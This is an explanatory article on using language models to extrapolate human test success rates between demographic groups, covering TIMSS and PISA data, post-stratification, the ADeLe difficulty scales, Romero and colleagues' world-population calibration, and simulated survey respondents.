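# Using language models to extrapolate human performance between demographic groups

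## Why the choice of human sample matters when AI is compared with people

Extrapolating human performance between demographic groups means using one group's test results to estimate how a different group would have done. Researchers in AI evaluation and educational testing have started to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make these estimates, on the theory that a model trained on so much human writing has learned a good deal about what different groups of people know. They need such estimates because data is scarce. Developers and journalists often compare AI systems with "humans", but the people who have taken a given test tend to be schoolchildren of one age, volunteers on a website, or adults in one rich country.

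### One question, many success rates

How many scoops of flour does it take to fill a 6 kg bag if each scoop holds 1/5 kg? This question comes from the 2003 round of TIMSS, an international study that gives the same mathematics and science questions to national samples of pupils. According to the booklet of released questions, *TIMSS 2003 8th-Grade Mathematics Concepts and Mathematics Items*, 79% of eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) in Singapore gave the correct answer, 30, compared with 52% in the United States, 6% in Ghana and an international average of 38%. Each of these figures is a success rate, the share of a group of people who answer a given test item correctly, so it describes both the item and the group.

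Suppose an AI system gets half of such questions right. It scores well above the international average, about the same as American pupils and far below pupils in Singapore. These three comparisons with "humans" give different results even though all the pupils are in the same school grade in the same year.

A single correction can't reliably carry results from one country to another, because a country's advantage can reverse from one item to the next. In the same booklet, Egyptian pupils scored 58% and American pupils 36% on a bare sum, 3/5 + (3/10 × 4/15), but on the flour question Egyptian pupils scored 17% and American pupils 52%. Curriculum is the obvious possible explanation, but whatever the reason, anyone translating results between these two countries has to do it item by item.

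"Human level" has no meaning unless the humans are specified, and AI researchers have chosen very different groups. For the original ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles, the early human scores of 97% and 98% on the private tasks came from two people (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The people in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) are professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would score a system by the percentage of that sample it outperforms. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026)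 would use the entire world population, which they acknowledge includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline and may be easier for AI to match. They also cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that small samples and convenience samples are pervasive in comparisons of AI with people.

### Who could have been in the sample

A sample's sampling frame, the list or rule that determines who could have been included, deserves as much attention as its size. PISA, the school test run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), has a very large sample. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* covers more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, who represent around 33 million 15-year-olds. But Romero and colleagues describe the frame for the 2009 round as limited to students between 15 years 3 months and 16 years 2 months old who attend grade 7 or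 above. It therefore excludes 15-year-olds who have left school, as well as all adults.

The group a sample is drawn from can also change while its definition stays the same. Costa Rica's reading and mathematics results appeared to fall between 2015 and 2025. Over the same years, the number of 15-year-olds eligible for the test rose, although the country had fewer 15-year-olds. OECD's *Fifteen-year-old students in Costa Rica and the context in which they learn* links the apparent decline to teenagers from marginalised groups entering school and so becoming eligible. It finds no decline among the better-off students whose situation had not changed.

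Performance varies widely between education systems, even among 15-year-olds in school who take the same test. In 11 of the education systems in OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, more than 75% of students fall short of baseline proficiency in science, while in seven others fewer than 15% do. The sample also excludes adults, who make up most of the world's population.

### Reweighting, and where it runs out

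Survey researchers have a standard remedy for a lopsided sample, called post-stratification. They split the sample into demographic cells, measure the result in each cell, and then average the cells using the target population's proportions instead of the sample's:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{target}} = \sum_c w_c \, p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the success rate measured in cell $c$ and $w_c$ is that cell's share of the target population.

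Suppose 70% of graduates and 30% of people without a degree can solve a test item. In a sample that is 80% graduates, 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62% will solve it. In a population that is only 20% graduates, the figure is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38%. The results differ only because the share of graduates differs, so a researcher who knows the rate for each group can calculate the second figure without testing more people.

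The method requires that the people tested in each cell resemble the untested people in that cell, and that every cell have a measured rate. The first condition is doubtful when the non-graduates tested are those who volunteer for online reasoning tests. The second is hard to meet because two sexes, six age bands, four levels of schooling and 190 countries already make 9,120 cells, and each needs enough people who have answered the item at hand. Statisticians can use data from neighbouring cells to estimate the rate in a cell with few people, but only if people in those neighbouring cells have been tested.

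Language models are meant to fill a gap in the human data, which don't adequately represent most of the world. The main sample for ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, includes nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries, but Romero and colleagues report that roughly three-quarters of them were in the United States and that most were students. That leaves an average of about 120 people for each other country, before any split by age or education. Another of their datasets comes from 189 residents of the US and the UK and can't be reweighted because it has no individual-level information.

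### Two ways of asking a model

The focal group is the group whose success rate has been measured. The reference group is the group whose rate the researcher wants to know, such as everyone who took the test or everyone alive. Demographic extrapolation estimates the reference group's rate from the focal group's result and descriptions of both groups.

The simpler way to get such an estimate is to ask the model for it directly. Romero and colleagues give a model a PISA question about the walking speed of a man with a known pace length, tell it who sat the test and that 19% of them succeeded, and ask what percentage of the world population would succeed under similar exam conditions. Here the model is correcting a measured figure, but without the 19% it would have only the question and a description of some people to go on.

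The other way is to have the model take the test. In a role-play simulation, the researcher prompts the model to answer as a particular person, repeats this for many described people, and counts the answers. Each prompted model is a simulated respondent, and a set of them is often called a "silicon sample". In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built "classrooms" of models playing 4th-, 8th- or 12th-grade students of varying proficiency, and compared the resulting item difficulties with statistics from the US national school assessment. They found that the models judged difficulty poorly when asked directly, but the simulations gave promising results under the right conditions. The choice between the two methods can therefore matter a lot. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

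Survey simulation has this distinction too, plus a hybrid. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) has each simulated person state a probability for every answer option (30% for A, 70% for B) and averages these over the group. The alternative is for each to pick a single option, after which the group's share for option $x$ is just a count:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{x}^{(j)} = x\}$$

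where $N$ is the number of simulated people, $\hat{x}^{(j)}$ is the option that person $j$ chose, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if that option was $x$ and 0 otherwise.

The two methods can fail for different reasons. A direct estimate depends on the model having roughly accurate information about how groups perform. A simulation requires the model to answer as the group would, including its mistakes, so about 94 of 100 simulated Ghanaian eighth-graders should get the flour question wrong. Counting answers also adds random error, typically about five points with 100 independent answers and a true rate of 38%.

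### Judging an estimate

To test any of this, a researcher takes items for which the reference group's true rates are known and compares them with the estimates. The most readable summary is the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimate and truth regardless of direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{p}_i - p_i|$$

An error of 0.05 means that the estimates miss by five percentage points on average. (Its cousin, the root mean squared error, squares the misses before averaging and so punishes large ones more.)

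Pearson's correlation $r$ is 1 when the estimates and the true rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's $\rho$ is the same measure applied to ranks, so it is 1 whenever the estimates put the items in the right order from easiest to hardest. Adding the same amount to every estimate changes neither correlation. If the true rates on four items are 90, 70, 50 and 30%, and the estimates are 65, 45, 25 and 5%, both correlations are 1 even though every estimate is 25 points too low.

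Real data can also combine a high correlation with a large error. On twelve consecutive fractions and decimals items from the TIMSS booklet, including the flour question, Singapore's unaltered success rates have a Pearson correlation of about 0.81 with the international averages. Used as guesses at those averages, they have a mean absolute error of 31 points. American rates used in the same way correlate only slightly better, at 0.85, but their mean absolute error is less than nine points.

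When Romero and colleagues had GPT-5 Chat estimate the world population's success rates on PISA items, its estimates correlated at 0.90 with the rates in the PISA sample but differed from them by about 26 points on average. Part of that difference is presumably real, because the PISA sample includes only 15-year-olds in school. Nobody knows how much of it is error, because nobody has measured the world population's success rates on these items. The correlation doesn't help, since it would be just as high whether the true difference between the two populations was 10 points or 40.

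The exercise with the American rates is also an example of a baseline: a simple method, with no language model in it, that shows how much accuracy comes for free. Easy items are easy in most places, so even a crude guess will correlate with the truth, and a model earns credit only for what it adds to that. Leaving the focal group's rate unchanged is the natural baseline for demographic extrapolation. For survey answers, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses one that needs no information about the person at all, namely how often other respondents gave each answer. (Confusingly, AI evaluators also say "human baseline" for the human score itself.)

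### Difficulty as a property of the item

Test designers have long wanted a measure of difficulty that doesn't move with the group. Classical test theory doesn't offer one: there, difficulty simply *is* the proportion correct, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) explains. Item response theory tries to separate the two. It gives each person an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$ on the same scale, and in its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, the probability of a correct answer is

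$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty $b$ has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% for someone one unit above that level and 12% for someone two units below it. A group's success rate is the average of its members' probabilities, so the same item has a higher success rate in a stronger group. If this model held everywhere, extrapolating to a new population would require only that population's distribution of ability.

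But it can't hold everywhere. In the formula, an item with a lower $b$ is easier for every person and therefore for every group. American pupils found the flour question easier than the bare fraction sum (52% against 36% correct), but Egyptian pupils found it much harder (17% against 58%), so no single pair of difficulties fits both countries.

Item difficulties normally come from field testing, which again requires people: test companies include new, unscored items in live exams and analyse the responses. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for respondents by having a language model rate each item against written rubrics. The model assigns a demand level, from 0 to 5 or more, for each ability the item requires. These levels describe the task but do not by themselves show how many people can do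 it.

### Opinions and right answers

Much of the evidence on simulated people comes from opinion surveys, and it applies only partly to tests. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points out that some questions, such as whether an act is morally permissible, may have no single correct answer. For these questions, a simulation has to reproduce how a group's views are spread over the options. A test item has one correct option, which a capable model can usually identify, and the simulation has to estimate how many people can't. A model could predict very accurately how Americans of different ages divide over a moral question and still estimate poorly how many of them can solve a problem about scoops of flour.

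## The case for letting models translate test results to the world population

The most detailed proposal for using language models this way is a February 2026 preprint by Romero and colleagues. They want a scale for each ability, with a given level corresponding to about the same share of the world's population on every scale. An evaluator could then say that a system reasons as well as the top one in a thousand people and knows as much as the top one in ten. That would be more informative than saying it beat "humans" on one test and lost to them on another.

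Every human sample is partial, so Romero and colleagues use the whole world population as their one fixed reference. But it is impractical to give every AI benchmark to a representative sample of the world, and researchers seldom publish human results for each question along with details of who answered. The team therefore turns to language models, which they hypothesize "condense rich information about human populations".

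Prompting an existing model takes less time and money than fine-tuning a model on human results, having human experts do the extrapolating, or testing an unbiased sample of the world population. If the method works, researchers could also put years of published benchmark results on a human scale without testing more people.

Romero and colleagues treat the choice of reference group as a convention, like the choice of the metre or the degree Celsius. Once the scale exists, any group of people can be placed on it. Educated PISA students, for instance, might score above the world average in metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and below it in everyday knowledge. This defends using the world population as the reference group, but placements on the scale will still be wrong if the estimates of what that population can do are wrong.

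### Five sets of human results

The method needs questions that people have already answered, so Romero and colleagues assembled five sources, including UK Biobank and ReliabilityBench. UK Biobank is a health study of more than 500,000 British adults, many of whom took a short reasoning test on a touchscreen. ReliabilityBench is a set of questions, including sums, scrambled words, geography and science, designed to compare what people find difficult with what language models get wrong.

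| Source | Who took the test | Text-only questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 400,000 to 450,000 students aged 15 or just over, in 57 countries | 64 (12 mathematics, 32 reading, 20 science) |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | National samples of pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR | Nearly 97,000 people with a mean age of 26, plus a later study of about 145,000 English speakers, 240 Chinese secondary pupils and 106 German university students | 25 (9 letter and number series, 16 verbal reasoning) |
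| UK Biobank | 168,415 UK adults from a cohort aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK, aged 19–78 | 401 |

(Romero and colleagues date the PISA data to 2009, but the technical report they cite for it covers the 2006 round.)

Every question that requires a picture was dropped so that text-only models could read the rest, and each answer was counted as right or wrong. Test conditions still differ a great deal. UK Biobank participants had two minutes for all 13 questions, so a low success rate on a late question may mean that people ran out of time.

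The five sources cover children, teenagers and adults up to old age, a wider age range than most human baselines. But none of them includes a representative sample of adults in a poor country, so estimates for these adults depend almost entirely on the model.

### Eighteen scales of demand

Because a success rate doesn't show which ability a question tests, Romero and colleagues use ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of scales that Zhou and colleagues developed, to identify it. *Nature* published the ADeLe paper in April 2026, according to the publications list in Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

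ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge: natural, social, applied and formal sciences, and the everyday knowledge that most people in a society pick up. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a task harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books, tests or on the internet. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that all have to be correct, where each addition is as easy as it would be alone but there are ten chances to make a mistake.

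On each scale, level 0 means the task doesn't need the ability, and the rubric gives three example tasks for every level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab quotes some of these examples in its analysis of the scales, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*. For spatial reasoning about physical objects, copying text from one document to another is level 0, picturing where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device is level 5. Most of the knowledge scales follow the school system, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

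Each question gets a separate level on every scale. One example from Zhou and colleagues is the Sally-Anne test from psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. This question may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 benchmark questions this way, producing 289,944 ratings, and checked the model's ratings against those of human raters.

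The scales are meant to explain and predict what AI systems can do. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail, because its second ability is too low. This prediction doesn't use human success rates, and it works even if the steps on different scales are of unequal size. A comparison with humanity does depend on the size of the steps, and the rubrics don't guarantee that going from level 2 to level 3 in spatial reasoning rules out as many people as the same step in volume. Romero and colleagues set out to measure those steps.

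### The prompt

For each question, a language model has to estimate the world population's success rate from the focal group's measured rate. The prompt has six parts: an introduction to the dataset, a description of the focal group, the question, the focal group's success rate, a description of the reference group, and an instruction.

Romero and colleagues print the PISA question about walking speed as their example. The prompt states that the students came from 57 countries and represent about 20 million 15-year-olds, and then gives the question. The question includes a formula for men, $n/P = 140$, where $n$ is the number of steps per minute and $P$ is the length of a pace in metres. Students must calculate the walking speed of Bernard, whose pace is 0.80 metres, in metres per minute and in kilometres per hour.

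A student has to notice that the formula gives steps per minute, not speed. Bernard takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 km/h. The prompt also includes the students' success rate of 19%.

The instruction lists factors for the model to consider, including the distribution of people across countries and ages, health, access to education, forgetting, and cognitive decline. The model must then give the probability that a person chosen at random from the world population in 2025 would answer correctly.

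In this example, the space for describing the reference group is blank. The model therefore has to supply its own estimates of how many people in the world are under ten, how many left school before seeing a formula like Bernard's, and how much algebra a 50-year-old remembers. It also has to weigh these factors for this question. Most of them would push the estimate below 19%, but on a question about everyday life, adults might well do better than 15-year-olds. A fixed discount for "the rest of the world" would not account for this, which is a good reason to consider each question separately.

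Romero and colleagues used five models, all from 2025: GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3. The models had no tools such as web search and ran at low temperature, a setting that makes their output less random. Each prompt came in 27 paraphrases that kept the same facts but varied the order of the sections, the connecting phrases and the format of the numbers. The paraphrases test whether wording affects the answer, but they can't detect a factual error about the world, because a model may repeat it in all 27 versions.

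Romero and colleagues validate the method by using the same prompt to have models estimate the success rate of a reference group whose true rate is known. The best model's average error was 3 percentage points on ICAR and 12 on TIMSS.

### From percentages to levels

The next step is to convert the estimated success rates into levels, so that they can be compared with the levels from the rubrics. Romero and colleagues start from what they call the standard ADeLe assumption, that each step up in level divides the share of people who succeed by the same number, the base $B$:

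$$p(L) = \sqrt{B} \cdot B^{-L}$$

With $B = 10$, about 32% of the world's population should succeed at level 1, 3.2% at level 2, 0.32% at level 3, and 0.0032%, or roughly a quarter of a million people, at level 5. The factor $\sqrt{B}$ puts each level in the middle of a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale. Level 1 covers questions that 10% to 100% of people can answer, level 2 covers those that 1% to 10% can answer, and so on.

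The formula fails at level 0, where it gives a probability of $\sqrt{10}$, or 316%. This matters little in practice, because level 0 means the question doesn't need the ability at all, and Romero and colleagues use only levels 1 to 5 to fit their lines. But the formula still describes only part of the ADeLe scale.

Turned around, with $B$ set to 10, the formula gives an "empirical difficulty level" for any question with an estimated world success rate $p$:

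$$L = -\log_{10}\left(\frac{p}{\sqrt{10}}\right)$$

Suppose a model estimates that 8% of the world could work out Bernard's walking speed. Dividing 0.08 by 3.162 gives 0.0253, and the negative logarithm of that is the level, 1.60. An estimate of 4% would give a level of 1.90. Halving the success rate always adds 0.30, whereas a fall of four percentage points from 80% to 76% adds only 0.02.

Errors at the bottom of the range therefore matter far more than errors at the top. The difference between 1% and 0.1% is a full level, but because it is less than one percentage point, it would barely affect an average error measured in points. A model whose estimates are accurate to within three points may still be unable to tell a level 2 question from a level 4 one, and the upper levels of the scales depend on such distinctions.

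Guessing creates a different problem. If a question has four options and everyone who can't solve it picks one at random, at least 25% of people will get it right, so its empirical level can't exceed 1.10 however hard it is. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions and some of the TIMSS questions are multiple choice. Zhou and colleagues added a separate measure, "unguessability", to account for this effect, but the formula for empirical difficulty has no term for guessing.

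### Fitting a base to each ability

Each question now has an empirical level, from the estimated world success rate, and 18 levels from the rubrics. Romero and colleagues first assign each question to the scale on which its demand is highest, or to several scales if there is a tie. A question with level 3 for quantitative reasoning, 3 for knowledge and 2 for comprehension would count towards the first two scales but not the third. This is meant to avoid judging a spatial scale, for example, by questions that are hard because of their vocabulary.

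This filter is fairly crude. Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of filter to score AI systems, and the Policy Lab illustrates its weakness with two questions rated level 5 for quantitative and logical reasoning. One is rated level 2 or below on every other scale, and the other is rated level 5 on all of them. The second is surely harder, but the filter counts both equally as evidence about reasoning.

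For each scale, Romero and colleagues then average the empirical difficulty of the questions at each rubric level, which leaves at most five points, and draw a straight line through them. They average first because easy questions far outnumber hard ones and would otherwise dominate the fit. The slope of the line, $m$, is the rise in empirical difficulty for each step up the rubric, and it gives the base:

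$$B = 10^m$$

If the two kinds of level rise at the same rate, the slope is 1 and the base is 10, as the standard assumption requires. With a slope of 1.5, each step up the rubric divides the share of people who succeed by about 32. With a slope of 0.1, each step divides it by only 1.26, so the share barely changes from one level to the next.

The table below shows the results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation among the points that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns show the published slopes and intercepts converted back into success rates. Under the standard assumption, these rates would be 32% and 0.3% for every scale.

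| Scale | Slope $m$ | Base $B$ | $R^2$ | World success rate at level 1 | At level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.50 | 32 | 0.65 | 35% | 0.04% |
| Attention and scan | 1.24 | 17 | 0.86 | 13% | 0.04% |
| Metacognition | 0.83 | 6.7 | 0.64 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Knowledge | 0.71 | 5.1 | 0.77 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Conceptualisation | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.98 | 54% | 5% |
| Atypicality | 0.48 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
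| Quantitative reasoning | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.57 | 19% | 6% |
| Comprehension | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.43 | 19% | 8% |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 3% | 2% |

Romero and colleagues conclude that no single base fits all abilities, so equal levels on different scales don't mean equal difficulty for people. On the fitted lines, about 1 person in 2,800 succeeds at level 3 for volume, compared with 1 in 1,400 at level 4 for knowledge. An evaluator who reported that a system had reached level 4 in knowledge but only level 3 in volume would wrongly suggest that the knowledge result is rarer among people.

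For the volume and attention scales, where difficulty rises faster than expected, they suggest moving some levels up and filling the gaps. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, they would move some high levels down and find harder tasks for new levels 4 and 5. They consider metacognition and knowledge already well calibrated. That seems generous for knowledge, because the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of 10,000 between levels 1 and 5 with a base of 10, but by a factor of about 670 with a base of 5.1.

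The success rates in the table also complicate the advice about spatial reasoning. On the fitted line, only about 3% of people succeed at level 1, where the standard assumption predicts 32%, so the supposedly easy questions are much too hard for their level. Romero and colleagues interpret the low base as a sign that the hard questions are too easy. They may be right, but moving the top levels down wouldn't fix the mismatch at level 1.

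Some of the lines are also weak evidence. The fit for atypicality has an $R^2$ of 0.12 from at most five points, so the data barely support a straight line. For modelling other minds and social cognition, the slope is negative, which would mean that more people succeed as the questions become more demanding. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples at levels 3 and 4, and they leave the scale out of their table of fits.

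Averaging logarithms makes the lines sensitive to a few very low estimates. If a level has two questions with estimated success rates of 50% and 0.05%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but the average of their empirical levels is 2.30, which corresponds to a success rate of 1.6%. This may help explain some of the strange values. According to the Policy Lab, level 5 on the volume scale begins at about 16 hours of work for a competent person, and each level is a tenfold change in time, so level 3 would start at about ten minutes. Most adults regularly complete tasks longer than that, so a success rate of 1 in 2,800 probably reflects the particular questions in the pool rather than long tasks in general.

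### Whose estimates?

Romero and colleagues publish the bases without specifying which of the five models produced the underlying estimates, or whether they averaged several. The choice matters because the models' estimates for the world population differ widely. At most one set can be right, and each could lead to different bases. On the PISA questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differ from the students' measured success rates by 13 points on average, and GPT-4.1's by 33. On TIMSS, the average difference is 9 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and between 43 and 45 for the other four.

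The pool of questions makes the choice of model even more important. For each model, at least 74% of the reported world estimates are for ReliabilityBench questions, which only 189 people in two rich countries answered, while TIMSS contributes just 57 estimates. GPT-4.1's world estimates for ReliabilityBench correlate at 0.77 with the measured success rates. For the other four models the correlation is between 0.22 and 0.28, so the models' estimates differ substantially on which questions are hard. If the fit gives every estimate equal weight, a base may depend mostly on which model's estimates went into it.

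Romero and colleagues' explanation of the bases adds to the uncertainty. They attribute the steep slope for volume to the difficulty that transformers (the kind of neural network behind these models) have with longer inputs. But the vertical axis is supposed to show how often people fail, not how often AI systems do. One language model rates the demands of each question and another estimates the world's success rate, so both axes come from models, and human results enter only as a number in the prompt. Romero and colleagues deny that this is circular, arguing that a unit defined by the average human foot can still be used to measure feet.

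Romero shared some of the underlying data with the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, but the Lab still decided not to rely on the world estimates. In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* it calls extrapolation to the whole human population "too fragile for now". It kept the ADeLe scales and took its human reference from the measured international averages on 183 eighth-grade TIMSS questions. It used these to construct an imaginary pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solved and fails all the others, which roughly represents someone in the top fifth. It calculated this pupil's abilities much as Zhou and colleagues do for an AI system. Language models overtook the pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales where the Lab could make the comparison. We learn much less about humanity from this comparison than we would from a world-population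 scale, since the reference is a good student of 13 or 14, but all the success rates behind it come from children who sat the test.

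## The case for models as simulated respondents

Romero and colleagues' proposal depends on a language model having learned, from text by many people, how different groups think and answer. The best-known version of this idea comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), by political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives.

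Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 has many biases, which correspond to the many kinds of people whose writing it learned from, and that the right opening text can bring out the biases of a particular group. If that text describes the speaker as white, male, conservative and a strong Republican, the continuation should resemble what such people write. Most critics had instead treated a model's racial or political bias as a single defect of the whole system.

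Using a model as a simulated respondent requires what "Out of One, Many" calls algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model match those in real groups of people. The paper gives four criteria for it: readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones, readers can infer the described person's background from the answers, the answers follow naturally from the description, and the links between background, attitudes and behaviour match those in human data. Only the last criterion bears directly on success rates, because a simulated pupil can sound convincing and still get too many questions right.

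GPT-3's training text over-represents people who write online, so Argyle and colleagues take their descriptions of people from a representative survey instead. They call this silicon sampling. For a vote $V$ and a personal description, or backstory, $B$, it amounts to

$$P(V) = \sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\, P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

This is post-stratification, except that the model supplies the rate in each cell. No cell is empty, because the model will produce an answer for any person a researcher can describe. The accuracy of each answer depends entirely on the first factor.

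### The test on American voters

Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories based on participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, including their race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for".

The model's estimate of the Republican vote share was 1.3 percentage points too low for 2012, 4.5 too low for 2016 and 6 too high for 2020, an election held after its training text ended. Its guesses matched individual participants' reported votes 85%, 87% and 89% of the time in those years, so 2020 had both the best match for individuals and the largest error in the overall share.

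Much of this success probably comes from knowing people's party. The match was 97% for strong partisans, most of whom are easy to predict, and between 53% and 62% for independents, where a coin toss would be right about half the time. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. In a harder test, GPT-3 predicted a person's answer to one survey question from their answers to eleven others. The strength of the associations between answers differed from the human data by only 0.026 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that average.

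Other researchers soon proposed similar uses. Aher and colleagues reran classic studies with simulated participants and called these Turing Experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes them as covering behavioural economics, psycholinguistics, social psychology and collective intelligence. Horton suggested using models as simulated economic agents, and Dillion and colleagues considered using them as participants in psychology research. Cui and colleagues later repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

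### Why a chatbot may be the wrong model

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a more formal version of the theory. A pretrained model, one that has learned only to continue text, approximates a mixture over everyone who might be speaking:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $u$ is the next thing said, $c$ is the text so far and $z$ is the speaker's unknown state, including beliefs and goals. The more the text reveals about the speaker, the fewer possible speakers fit it. A few demographic traits fit a huge range of people, so a long life story or a sample of someone's speech works better.

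Companies then train these models further to be helpful assistants with one consistent voice, and Kang and colleagues argue that this damages the mixture. Across five collections of conversations, they found that pretrained models were better than their assistant versions at predicting what people wrote. This is a problem for role-play simulation, which mostly uses assistants, but it should matter less for a direct estimate like Romero and colleagues'.

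### Predicting the results of experiments

The largest success for simulated respondents so far is in predicting experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of respondents and the experimental materials, used it to simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the materials, and took the difference between versions as the predicted effect. They then scored the predictions against the participants' real answers.

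GPT-4's predictions of experimental effects correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results can't explain it. The correlation was lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but comparable to that of pooled experts.

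However, GPT-4 overestimated the sizes of the effects, by about a factor of two according to the economist Steve Bickley. He also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

An experimental effect is also easier to predict than a level, because it is a difference between two levels. If 30% of real people agree with a statement after one message and 35% after another, a simulation that produces 60% and 65% predicts the effect perfectly, even though both levels are 30 points off. A success rate is a level, so the same simulation would be useless for estimating one. Extrapolating from one group to another also involves a difference, but between kinds of people rather than messages. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was weaker at predicting such differences,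 with low correlations for effects that vary by gender or ethnicity. Correlations were also low for field experiments.

Newer models can also forecast effect sizes fairly well when researchers ask for them directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. For 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the forecast was simply the average effect from the other papers. On an IQ-type scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, those errors would be about 0.8 and 1.2 points.

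The advantage is smaller in the mean error (0.098 against 0.122), which gives more weight to large misses. But the models' stated uncertainty was also informative, since their 80% intervals contained the real result about as often as they should. This is good evidence that models contain information about how human populations behave. Because the exercise involved no simulated people, it supports asking models for direct estimates more than it supports role-play.

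### What a two-hour interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulates particular individuals, which takes far more human data. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which shows how consistent each person's responses are.

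A 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations. The table shows how often each method reproduced a person's answers to the General Social Survey. The simulations never received the person's answer to the question they were predicting.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
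| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and other survey answers, using a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version produced the often-quoted claim that such simulations are 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. Dividing the newer averages in the same way gives about 92% for the best simulation without fine-tuning, but this is less impressive than it sounds because always choosing the most common answer gives 75%.

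Demographics add barely one point to that simple guess. A demographic profile therefore reveals little about one person, which means that much of a role-play simulation is invented. This doesn't refute demographic extrapolation, which needs only the group's proportions. A model may correctly estimate that 40% of a group disagree with a statement and still do best by guessing "agree" for every member.

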